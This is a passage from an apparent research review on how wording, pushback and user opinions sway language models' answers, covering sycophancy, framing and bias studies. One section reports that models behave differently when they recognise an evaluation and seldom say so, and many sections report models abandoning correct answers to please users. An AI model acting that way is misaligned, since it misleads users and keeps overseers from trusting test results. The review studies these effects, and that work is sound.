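Published figures vary just as widely. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with accuracy ranging from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing also cites a study in which harmless changes to the input explained nearly half of the variance in performance. A share is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the questions, and reporting the shift separately for settled and unsettled questions is more useful.

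A small share does not justify testing with only one wording. Messing shows that adding wordings reduces the error from wording, but adding questions does not. A thousand more questions with the same slant would only give a more precise estimate of the slanted result.

### What a flip rate hides

Even with a proper control, one flip rate can combine quite different kinds of behaviour. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* separates them by replaying short conversations with eleven commercial models, about 760,000 times in all. Each replay contains a question, an answer the model has already given, one line of pushback, and a request to answer again. The control is the same conversation with the pushback deleted. The effect of a line is

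$$\Delta = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{pushback}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{no pushback})$$

The control is necessary because some models change their answers unprompted. On the longest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about a quarter of the time.

Most of the questions came from 240 short moral stories. In one family of pushback, the user asserts the opposite verdict ("I'm fairly confident this was wrong"). In the other, the user disputes the answer without proposing a verdict ("I don't think your answer is right"). These are the effects in percentage points:

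| Model | User asserts the opposite | User only disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 would rank far above Sonnet 5 on a benchmark that tested only responses to stated opinions, but below it on one that tested only responses to disputes. Across ten models, rankings correlated at 0.82 within the opinion family and 0.88 within the dispute family, but at −0.01 between the two. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that, in smaller models, a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" acted through largely different attention heads.

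The average also combines questions on which the model was settled with those on which it was not. The study asked every moral question 21 times beforehand to see how evenly the model's own answers split. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model was close to undecided than on those it always answered the same way. Sonnet 5 shifted by 92 points on its ten near-undecided stories. Opinions could also change answers to settled questions. In one story the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 trials, but called it wrong once the user did. Settled questions were so numerous that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions influenced most.

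A third set of results comes from arithmetic puzzles, where a flip can be a correction or a new error, and a flip rate counts both the same way. Under most of the civil pushback lines, Sonnet 4.6 reworked the sum in 70–91% of its replies, compared with 15% without pushback. When the user gave an opposing opinion, it abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16 points. In one puzzle, Haiku had to say whether a counter would end above or below 93.5. The true value was 87, and Haiku had said 93, which is wrong but on the correct side. When the user claimed that the counter ended higher, Haiku announced a careful recalculation, showed none of it, and changed its answer to 94.

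Not every model is easily swayed. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers when given an opposing opinion, and GPT-6 Astra changed 2 of its 24,000 answers in the main moral test.

### Asking about both sides

If a user says "I think books are better than movies" and the model agrees, it may be flattering the user or it may prefer books. Only testing the opposite statement as well can distinguish the two. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, put both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B, a small open model. It agreed 90% of the time when told that books are better, and disagreed about as often when told that movies are better. The first result alone would have looked like sycophancy, but together they look more like a stable preference. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with the user whichever animal they favoured.

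Buchan measures this by taking the lower of the two rates of agreement:

$$M = \min\left(P(\text{agree} \mid \text{user says } A),\; P(\text{agree} \mid \text{user says not-}A)\right)$$

A model that agrees with one side 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time scores 0.10, while one that agrees with both 90% of the time scores 0.90. The measure does not detect when a model rejects both sides. Rejecting both can be reasonable on a question about cats and dogs, but not on whether the Earth is flat or round.

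On the topics where Llama agreed with both sides, it agreed an average of 93% of the time when the prompt cast it as a friend in a casual conversation, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% when the prompt cast it as an expert. The casual prompt also asked for a genuine opinion and added "I think", so the result doesn't show which of these changes mattered. But someone who tested only the neutral prompt would have missed nearly all of the sycophancy.

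Testing both sides can also reveal harm from a remedy. Buchan altered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with disagreement, which cut sycophantic agreement by 89%. But this made the model more likely to disagree in general, and its agreement with the correct versions of false statements such as "The Earth is flat" fell by 14%. Testing only the false versions would have missed this, because the model already rejected them.

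### A measure that needs no correct answers

Many questions worth asking have no answer key. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, get round this by adding a nudge towards an answer to one copy of a question and a nudge away from it to another. Whatever the correct answer is, it is the same for both copies. Their score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge towards it}) + \tau}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge away from it}) + \tau}$$

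where $\tau$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score of zero means that the nudges made no difference, 0.30 means that the model chose the answer twice as often when nudged towards it, and a negative score means that it moved against the nudge. For the four boiler questions the score is $\log_{10}(0.60/0.35)$, or 0.23.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral disputes, debate questions, and choices between two machine-written answers, using nudges that ranged from "maybe" to "certainly". Scores were mostly positive and tended to rise with the certainty expressed. On the moral disputes, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13. Instructions such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest and most consistent effect. Leading questions ("Isn't it certainly A?") had a much weaker effect in several cases, so the tenant's "Isn't it dangerous?"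 may steer a chatbot less than a flat assertion would.

The ratio makes large scores hard to interpret. A change from 1% to 2% gets the same score as a change from 40% to 80%. The highest score in the study, 5.97 for Mistral, is possible only if the model almost never picks the answer after a nudge away from it. The size of the score then depends mainly on $\tau$, which was one millionth. With a $\tau$ of 0.01, the same behaviour would score about 2. The signed shift avoids both problems and, like the ratio, needs no answer key.

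The score also counts any shift in the answer as a fault, on the grounds that "I'm certain" adds no facts. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that a small shift might be justified, since a user's belief is some evidence, though weak. A shift that makes an answer several times as likely is much harder to defend.

Bhalla and Gligorić then used the same idea as a remedy. Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked poorly and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Their alternative gave the model ten worked examples and had it follow five steps: state what the user suggests, consider the answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, answer as if the user had suggested nothing, and then decide. On debate questions with the strongest nudges, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Gemma 3 still scored 0.37, and Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected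 to −0.37, disagreeing with users because they had expressed a view.

A model could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer, but the models tested still gave a mixture of "yes" and "no", and Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence. The plain instruction allowed a one-word reply, while the five steps let the model write out its reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from reasoning of any kind rather than from imagining the opposite suggestion.

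### How the measurement can mislead

Two wordings often differ in more ways than the tester intended. Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval, a benchmark whose results suggested that models give in more when a user objects before they answer than afterwards. In the two milder forms of the objection, only the early version named a particular answer ("I think the answer is B"). When Gupta and colleagues made both versions name an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of their five tests. Naming an answer had raised agreement with the user by 14 to 49 points. Even moving the formatting instruction changed the results, in opposite directions for two models given the same questions.

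Yes-or-no answers mix the verdict with a preference for a word. Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" to "Is the boiler safe?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Is the boiler dangerous?" 80% of the time. Both answers mean "safe". By the formula for yes/no bias in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the chatbot has a pull of 0.30 + 0.20 − 1, or −0.5, which is a strong lean towards "no". Huang also measures the verdict itself, in a way that cancels this pull:

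$$z = p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1$$

Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the chance of the verdict "safe" when "yes" means safe, and $p_{\text{no}}$ is the chance when "no" means safe. The result is 0.1, which only slightly favors "safe". Pushback in the middle of a test can change the pull towards "yes" or "no". *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that pushback shifted models towards "no" far more often than towards "yes".

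Balancing the two phrasings doesn't always expose the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91, which Huang traced to the word "no" (−0.70) and the printed order of the options (−0.21). GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no pull and would have passed, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it showed a pull of 0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question. In the ordinary format, a bias against the word "yes" could have cancelled out this pull.

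Forcing a choice between fixed options can also distort an answer, and researchers disagree about the direction. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' choices became closer to random after a correction for option order and labels, and another in which cultural effects grew stronger without fixed options. Huang instead lets the model state its decision in its own words and has a second model classify it. Two classifiers from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the statements that both scored.

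Free text can also make a model look steadier. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong for using a synonym. Using a model as the judge reduced this problem, but it adds another source of error. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

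A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, and found that the bias fell sharply in almost every model when the prompt included a sentence saying it was part of an evaluation. Models can also notice a test without being told. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six open models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary use. Models' replies don't reliably reveal this awareness. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions.

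A set of matched questions about one boiler probably looks like a test to the model, so its answers may shift less with the wording than they would in ordinary conversations. A tester can place the wordings inside realistic chats and add a sentence warning of a test to a random half of them. If the warning reduces the shift, the model's behaviour depends on whether it expects a test. If the warning makes no difference, expecting a test may not affect the model's answers, or the model may have recognised the test without the warning.

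## How far wording moves current models

Published effects of wording range from under one percentage point to more than forty, and much of that spread comes from the kind of question. If a chatbot can correctly name the gas that makes up most of the air, it can keep to that answer when a user suggests another gas. It has less to base an answer on when someone asks whether to name a cat Luna. Most of the studies described here appeared in the second half of 2026, though many of the models they tested are older.

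### Questions with a correct answer

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) collected 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics to build *FramingQA*. In one case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the model has to classify the legal issue. The right category is "courts", but "consumer" is a tempting wrong answer.

They slanted the questions in three ways. Some questions named a category ("Is this a consumer question?"), some gave a reason as the grounds for the answer ("based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store"), and some opened with the reason and then named the category. They tested the law, finance and medicine questions on nine open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

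On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time with neutral wording. Accuracy rose to 70–90% when the wording favoured the right answer, and in most models it fell below the neutral figure when the wording favoured a wrong one. Naming a wrong category in the question caused most of the drop, leaving accuracy between 28% and 61% depending on the model. Adding a misleading reason before the wrong category made little further difference.

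When the misleading reason was given only as grounds for the answer, accuracy was 67–85%, higher than with the neutral question. Kim and colleagues conclude that such a reason adds almost nothing once the question itself is slanted. A simpler explanation for the high scores may be that this version still includes the right answer. In their published example, it asks whether the case is a "courts" question and gives a bad reason for that answer.

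Kim and colleagues also counted the cases in which a model got every version right. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 48–60%, but models got every version right in only 1.4–35.2% of cases. On yes-or-no questions, no model did so in any case.

Part of this is arithmetic, because each case had about 33 multiple-choice versions or 63 yes-or-no versions. A model that is right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would answer all 33 correctly in only 18% of cases and all 63 in 4%. With enough versions, a count of perfect cases will therefore make nearly any model look fragile, even one with high average accuracy.

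But the errors were concentrated in certain cases. Llama 3.1 70B had an average accuracy of 59%. If its errors had been spread randomly across cases, it would almost never have gotten a multiple-choice case right every time, but it did so for 31% of them. A model that always gets 31% of the cases right, and gets the others right 40% of the time, would produce both figures. So slanted wording may have no effect on one case and a large effect on another.

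The yes-or-no result is less informative than it looks. Half the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so random guessing would score 50%, and the models averaged 52–61%. Half the questions were also phrased like "This is not a courts question, correct?", which many people would find hard to answer with one word.

### What the user says about the answer

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) kept the question fixed and varied how the user stated an opinion about the answer. The study tested 14 open models on 42,608 trivia and science questions with short, checkable answers. It worded the opinion in 21 ways, such as "I am very sure that the answer is X" or "My friend said that the answer is X". X was right in one condition and wrong in another.

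Every model was most accurate when the prompt included a correct opinion and least accurate when it included a wrong one. Averaged over topics, a wrong opinion overturned about 20% of the answers a model got right without an opinion in the prompt, while a correct opinion fixed about 53% of those it got wrong. A user who is usually right therefore benefits somewhat from a model whose answers shift toward the user's opinion.

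The most damaging version was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. The next worst, a claim that an expert in the area had said X, cut it by 16 points. The 16-point drop is a better guide to the effect an ordinary misleading remark can have, because the first version changes the question. It asks what "we" think right after stating it, so X is arguably the correct reply. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply be continuing the scenario in the prompt.

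The wording "I am not very sure that the answer is X" had the least influence, whether X was right or wrong. Attributing the answer to ChatGPT also had less influence than attributing it to most human sources. The user's claimed expertise, a threat to evaluate the response, and a plea not to be let down each changed accuracy by at most two points between versions. Mentions of high stakes changed it by at most four.

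The exact phrasing of a message can greatly change how often a model accepts a wrong answer. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in six African languages, then followed each correct first answer with a message naming a wrong option. The models chose that option 30.4 percentage points more often when the message presented it as correct than when it presented it only as a candidate. The increase was 42.5 points for one pair of phrasings and 20.1 for another. In the most extreme case, paraphrasing a message in Twi cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%. Any single estimate of the effect of asserting an answer therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of phrases as well as on the model.

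### A doctor's word against a layperson's

Seo and colleagues found that claimed expertise hardly mattered, but Ping, Çarık and colleagues found that it did matter in *Why LLMs Give In* (August 2026). They took 500 medical questions, wrote a plausible false claim about each, and had a physician check the claims. The user making the claim was presented as a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. The false claim came either in the first question or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly. Across 1.2 million trials with five open models, they counted how often a model gave up the correct answer for the false one.

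They report the results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the same model and medical question, the odds that the model gave in to a physician were 1.83 times the odds that it gave in to a layperson when the claim came in the first question, and 2.62 times when it came as a challenge. Medical students had almost as much influence as physicians, and nurses had much less.

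These ratios make the differences seem larger than they are. In first questions, the models gave in to 2.9% of physicians' claims and 2.0% of laypeople's, a difference of about one point. That would fit within the two points that Seo and colleagues allowed for expertise, so the two studies barely conflict. After a challenge, the rates were 9.0% and 5.1%, which would matter in a hospital.

Individual models differed widely from the average. When challenged, Qwen3-235B gave in to physicians 5.1% of the time and to laypeople 0.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B gave in to physicians 20.8% of the time and to laypeople 9.8%. GPT-OSS-120B gave in about 1% of the time or less, whoever was asking. It also judged all the answers, including its own, which is a slight concern, but its judgments agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 480 trials.

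Citing invented research for a false claim made models give in more often when the claim was in the first question (3.1% with multiple sources, 2.0% with none), but less often when it challenged an answer they had already given (5.7% with multiple sources, 8.7% with none). In their written reasoning, models examined the invented evidence more closely when they had their own answer to compare it with. Putting the verified answer in the model's standing instructions reduced how often they gave in in both settings, but did not stop it entirely.

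Some deference to a physician is reasonable, since physicians usually know more about medicine. The claim in this experiment was always false, so the results show the harm of deferring but not the benefit when the physician is right. They do show that a title, which anyone can type, can change a medical answer.

### Advice about an uncertain outcome

Wording can affect a model's answer more when the question asks for advice, because the model must decide whether a given chance of success is good enough. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this with the kind of reversal that Tversky and Kahneman used in their disease problem. They wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each, someone is considering a consequential step, such as having a treatment or making an investment.

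Every scenario appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. The gain version stated the chance of success, and the loss version stated the chance of not succeeding. A third version was meant to be neutral but also mentioned the good outcome, so the main comparison is between gain and loss. There were 2,880 prompts in total. Two people checked that the gain and loss versions of every scenario described the same decision and added no other hint.

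Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". This is how often the recommendation changed between the gain and loss versions:

| Model | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Overall, it changed in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, raises that figure, and the other six average about 27%.

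The models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 comparisons (0.63%). Nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 cases the model was uncertain when it read about the chance of success and said "no" when it read about the chance of failure. In another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all the changes, so the failure wording made the models more discouraging as well as less consistent.

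A test that counted only reversals would have found almost no effect. Whether the effect is small depends on what the user does with the answer. Someone who hears "uncertain" may look for more information or see a specialist, while someone who hears "no" may drop the idea.

The models also rated the same step 0.29 points riskier on a five-point scale under the loss wording. The gap was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 points when it was 80%. Three human raters, who didn't know which wording had produced which answer, compared 140 pairs of answers and saw a similar shift in how risky the step sounded.

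Zhang and colleagues then chose 32 scenarios, rewrote the prompts in a conversational style, and ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to the gain and loss wordings, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

As a remedy, they tried stating both probabilities in a standard form every time, whichever one the user had mentioned. When they compared the first gain answer with the first loss answer, the second with the second and so on, this cut the share of pairs that differed from 34.2% to 6.7%, about as much as answers ordinarily vary when a question is repeated. It also removed the difference in rated risk. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them only cut the share to 22.8%. A similar remedy worked on people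 in Druckman's experiments.

A program can apply this remedy before the model sees the question, or a person can type one more clause. It has been shown to work only on three models and 32 invented scenarios, and only for two-outcome probabilities. There is no such standard form when the framing comes from the choice of verb or the order of the options. Consistent advice can also be bad advice, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because a model can recommend the same bad investment under both wordings.

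### Existing policies and new ones

In October 2026 several outlets reported that chatbots favour the status quo. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) traces the finding to *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. The study used 11 models, but its main result comes from six.

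Wynes and colleagues wrote 24 policy dilemmas in which a climate benefit competes with something else, such as wildlife or consumer freedom. In one, a political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers ran each dilemma at every whole-percentage trade-off from 1 to 100 and collected 28,800 responses.

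The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

Some difference between the answers is reasonable because "this is already the law" is a fact, so calling this a framing effect is an overstatement. Repealing a policy has drawbacks that leaving it alone doesn't, and a policy that has survived for years has at least held up in practice, which a new proposal has not yet done. It is hard to say whether a 36-point difference is reasonable, since the dilemmas included no information about those drawbacks.

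A habit of answering "no", like the one Cheung and colleagues found, could also explain part of it. In the example, the model answers "no" to both "Should we introduce the pause?" and "Should we repeal the pause?", and both answers favour keeping things as they are. According to PsyPost, models in research on moral advice also endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. Asking "Should we keep the pause?" in the turbine question would help to separate a habit of answering "no" from a habit of favouring whatever exists.

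According to ScholarPeer, recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. Chatbots were 4.1 times as likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but Wynes and colleagues call that result tentative. Someone who already owns a charger also has a good reason to buy another electric car. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

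A questioner can exploit the difference without lying. Most proposals extend one existing policy and replace another, so each side can describe the option it prefers as the status quo. A landlord can ask about "keeping the current heating system", while the tenant asks about "continuing the programme of upgrades".

### Political questions

Information about the user can also shift a model's political answers. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers collected 16 million chatbot responses about an election and found that the answers tended to change, to varying degrees, when users added remarks such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compares 31 models with German survey respondents and reports that the environmental attitudes in the models' answers moved towards the ideology the user stated.

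Such a shift may be reasonable when a user asks which party's tax plan would suit them, because good answers differ from person to person, but it is a fault when the user asks which plan would raise more money, because that answer shouldn't depend on who is asking.

OpenAI tested its own models for political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic appeared in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. The answers stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones, and strongly liberal wording had the largest effect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models.

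*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as two requests to argue for opposing policies. A model counted as even-handed on a pair if it helped both sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the responses. All three models date from 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced theirs.

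The tests measure nearly opposite things. A model does well on OpenAI's if a slanted question doesn't slant its answer. It can do well on Anthropic's by writing equally persuasive essays for two opposing campaigns. This treats the two sides fairly, but each questioner's goal still determines what the answer argues for.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

People often ask a chatbot to confirm a choice they have already made. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 45 models on such questions in July 2026 and extended the study to 106 models by October. The questions cover 20 personal decisions, of which ten are matters of taste, such as what to call a cat, and ten have larger consequences, such as which job to take. Each decision has two options, neither of them correct. Parikh asked about both, so a model's own preference for one option cancels out.

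Each question had a neutral form, a form that ended in "right?" and a form that ended in "maybe?". Parikh also varied the question itself. These are the average shares of "yes":

| Question | Neutral | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Luna or Willow: is Luna the better choice? | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

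When the user adds "right?", some models agree less often and others more often. With the first question, 35 models agreed significantly less often and eight significantly more often. Agreement fell by 42 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and by 19 in both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but rose by 21 in DeepSeek-v3.2 and 24 in Phi-4. In five of six model families, adding "right?" had roughly no effect or raised agreement in the oldest releases, but lowered it in the newest.

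The measured effect of adding "right?" can also change sign depending on which neutral question is the baseline. With "Should I go with Luna?" as the baseline, 81 models agreed significantly less often after "right?" and none significantly more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement rose four points compared with the first neutral question, rose 29 compared with the second and fell one compared with the third. When a different neutral question raises agreement by ten points, agreement with "right?" rises by only about six, so the apparent effect of "right?" drops by about four. A company could therefore choose a baseline that makes its model appear to resist leading questions, or one that makes it appear not to.

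Some of the agreement among older models came only from a tendency to say "yes". When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, Phi-4's 24-point rise shrank to six points, but the newer models were still resistant.

That resistance also does not extend to every sign of what the user wants. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after "I've settled on it". Both wordings show what the user wants to hear, so a model that had learned to discount the user's wishes should have resisted both. These models seem to react to the form of a tag question, not to the wish behind it. Parikh suggests that training against sycophancy may have used requests of that form, but nobody outside the companies can check.

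Nearly every model agreed more often when a statement ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?", whichever question came with it. This is partly because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can be read as saying merely that Luna might be better, and either name might be. That reading fits "I should go with Luna, maybe?" less well, and there the gap was smaller, but still 21 points. The tenant who writes "I should ask for a new boiler, maybe?" may therefore be more likely to get a "yes" than one who sounds sure.

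Every answer had to be "yes" or "no", and a "no" could be a refusal to choose. A human coder read 47 longer replies that opened with "no" and classified 24 of them as refusals or "it depends". Lower agreement after "right?" may therefore mean that a model declined to endorse the choice, not that it argued against it.

### What carries over to newer models

It looks settled that a stated opinion pulls a model's answers towards it. This happened in all 14 models that Seo and colleagues tested, including the recent Gemma 4. A stated preference had the same effect in 105 of the 106 models that Parikh tested, which range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 5.5. The size of the effect is much less certain, and on factual questions it is probably smaller in larger models. When the question named a wrong category, Llama 3.1 answered correctly 34% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 61% with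 70 billion. Seo and colleagues also found that larger models abandoned correct answers less often, though most of the improvement came below 10 billion parameters. Larger models were no better at recovering from their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer.

In the factual studies, Kim and colleagues and Seo and colleagues had the models answer in a word or a short phrase, with no room to reason. The leading commercial models usually reason before they answer, and neither study included any of them, so the studies' percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

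Newer models do not clearly give more consistent advice when the wording changes. GPT-5 changed its recommendation slightly more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those Zhang and colleagues tested, so the 32.4% figure describes only those earlier models, which date from 2024 to early 2026. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold in newer models than its size, since all seven models rated the same step as riskier when they read about the chance of failure.

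Stability under one kind of wording is also a poor predictor of stability under another. GPT-6 Astra hardly ever gave up its moral verdicts in the pushback experiments described earlier, but in Parikh's test it said "yes" 32 points more often after "maybe?" than after "right?". The two tests differ in more than wording, because a model has a position to defend when it has given a moral verdict but not when it is asked about a cat's name. To find out whether a current model will be steered on a particular subject, a questioner still has to test it on that subject.

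## Rewording and repeating a question before trusting the answer

A person asking a chatbot a question can catch many wording effects with a few extra messages, without running hundreds of matched prompts. The procedure has three steps: settle what the question is, remove the asker's opinion from it, and ask it in more than one direction. Separate evidence supports each step, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

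### Settling what the question is

Suppose the tenant types, "Should I be worried about my boiler?" She might want to know how likely a leak is, what warning signs to look for, or whether she should complain. A chatbot will often pick one of these meanings without telling her.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit in five data-analysis agents. It used 51 prediction tasks, altered to hide which column of the data the agent should predict. One task originally asked for the number of bicycles people would hire. The altered version renamed that column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2", and told the agent to predict "value". Depending on the model, the agents predicted the decoy in 39–63% of tasks. Guessing would do about as badly, since nothing in the task identified the right column. The agents' real fault was that they almost never mentioned the problem.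 At most 4% of their final answers flagged the choice in a way that let the user overrule it.

When the agents could ask one question before starting, they predicted the decoy in only 2–24% of tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 with full instructions, 0.32 with the ambiguous ones and 0.52 when it could ask about them. These results are a best case, because the model that answered the agents' questions was always available and truthful, and most clients are not.

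The agents were also poor judges of when to ask. In a second set of tasks, which hid the scoring rule, GPT-5.4 never asked about it under a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of cases. Under a more permissive prompt, agents asked about tasks that were already clear, often about style. In the set with hidden columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones, but no model did this well on both sets.

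The tenant therefore can't count on the chatbot to notice what she left out. She can write down the event, the date and what would count as a "yes", or ask the chatbot to list the ways it could read her question before it answers. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models and found that more detailed prompts reduced most of the biases they studied, by up to 14.9%, but made one worse. This step takes a message and a minute's thought. If it fails, the reply will usually answer a question she didn't mean to ask, such as by giving her a plan when she wanted a probability.

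Some questions have no answer for the chatbot to find. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask chatbots subjective personal questions. In the title, "oracle" has its older sense of an authority that hands down verdicts. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is asking for a verdict, while one who asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair keeps the judgment for themselves. In two public collections of chats, users asked for a verdict in more than 90% of the personal questions about understanding people or judging conduct. Questions about what to do were split more evenly.

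People often don't realise they are doing this. Of 52 volunteers who donated their chat histories, about 141,000 messages in all, only 12 correctly named the kind of personal request they made most often. Among each person's subjective questions, the odds that a message asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year.

Cheng and colleagues found two ways to get fewer verdicts. Adding a sentence about the user's goal, such as wanting to figure the matter out for themselves, worked on all the models they tried. When they let the models choose the goal instead, three commercial models chose getting a fast answer as the user's goal in 47–58% of cases. Retraining four small open models on pairs of answers, with the less verdict-like answer marked as better, worked about as well as adding the sentence.

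Both had drawbacks. An automatic quality rating fell most for the models that gave the fewest verdicts. People comparing answers preferred the retrained models' answers 46% of the time. When asked which answer would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained models' answers 53% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. A list of considerations can still be unbalanced, because the choice of what to list can also lean towards the asker.

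### Taking the opinion out

The next step is to turn statements into questions. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and ten matching non-questions for each. For example, they reworded "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), with versions for and against. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

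Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to non-questions scored higher by 24% of the scale. Among the non-questions, sycophancy was lowest for plain statements, rose with "I believe", and rose only slightly more with "I am convinced".

They then tested rewriting as a remedy. These are the estimated levels of sycophancy, on a statistical scale where only the differences matter:

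| What happened to the user's statement | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as written | 1.13 |
| The model also had an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate model turned it into a question first | −0.55 |

The odds of an answer scoring above any given level are about one-fifth as high in the bottom row as in the top row. The instruction alone cuts them by a little less than half. Using a separate model probably works best because the model that answers never receives the opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction, so attributing the opinion to someone else is a poor substitute for deleting it.

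The size of the improvement is uncertain. The graders looked for excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, and a bare question gives the model little to agree or disagree with, so part of the drop may come from the way it was measured. The questions also had no correct answers, so the study can't show that rewriting made the answers more accurate.
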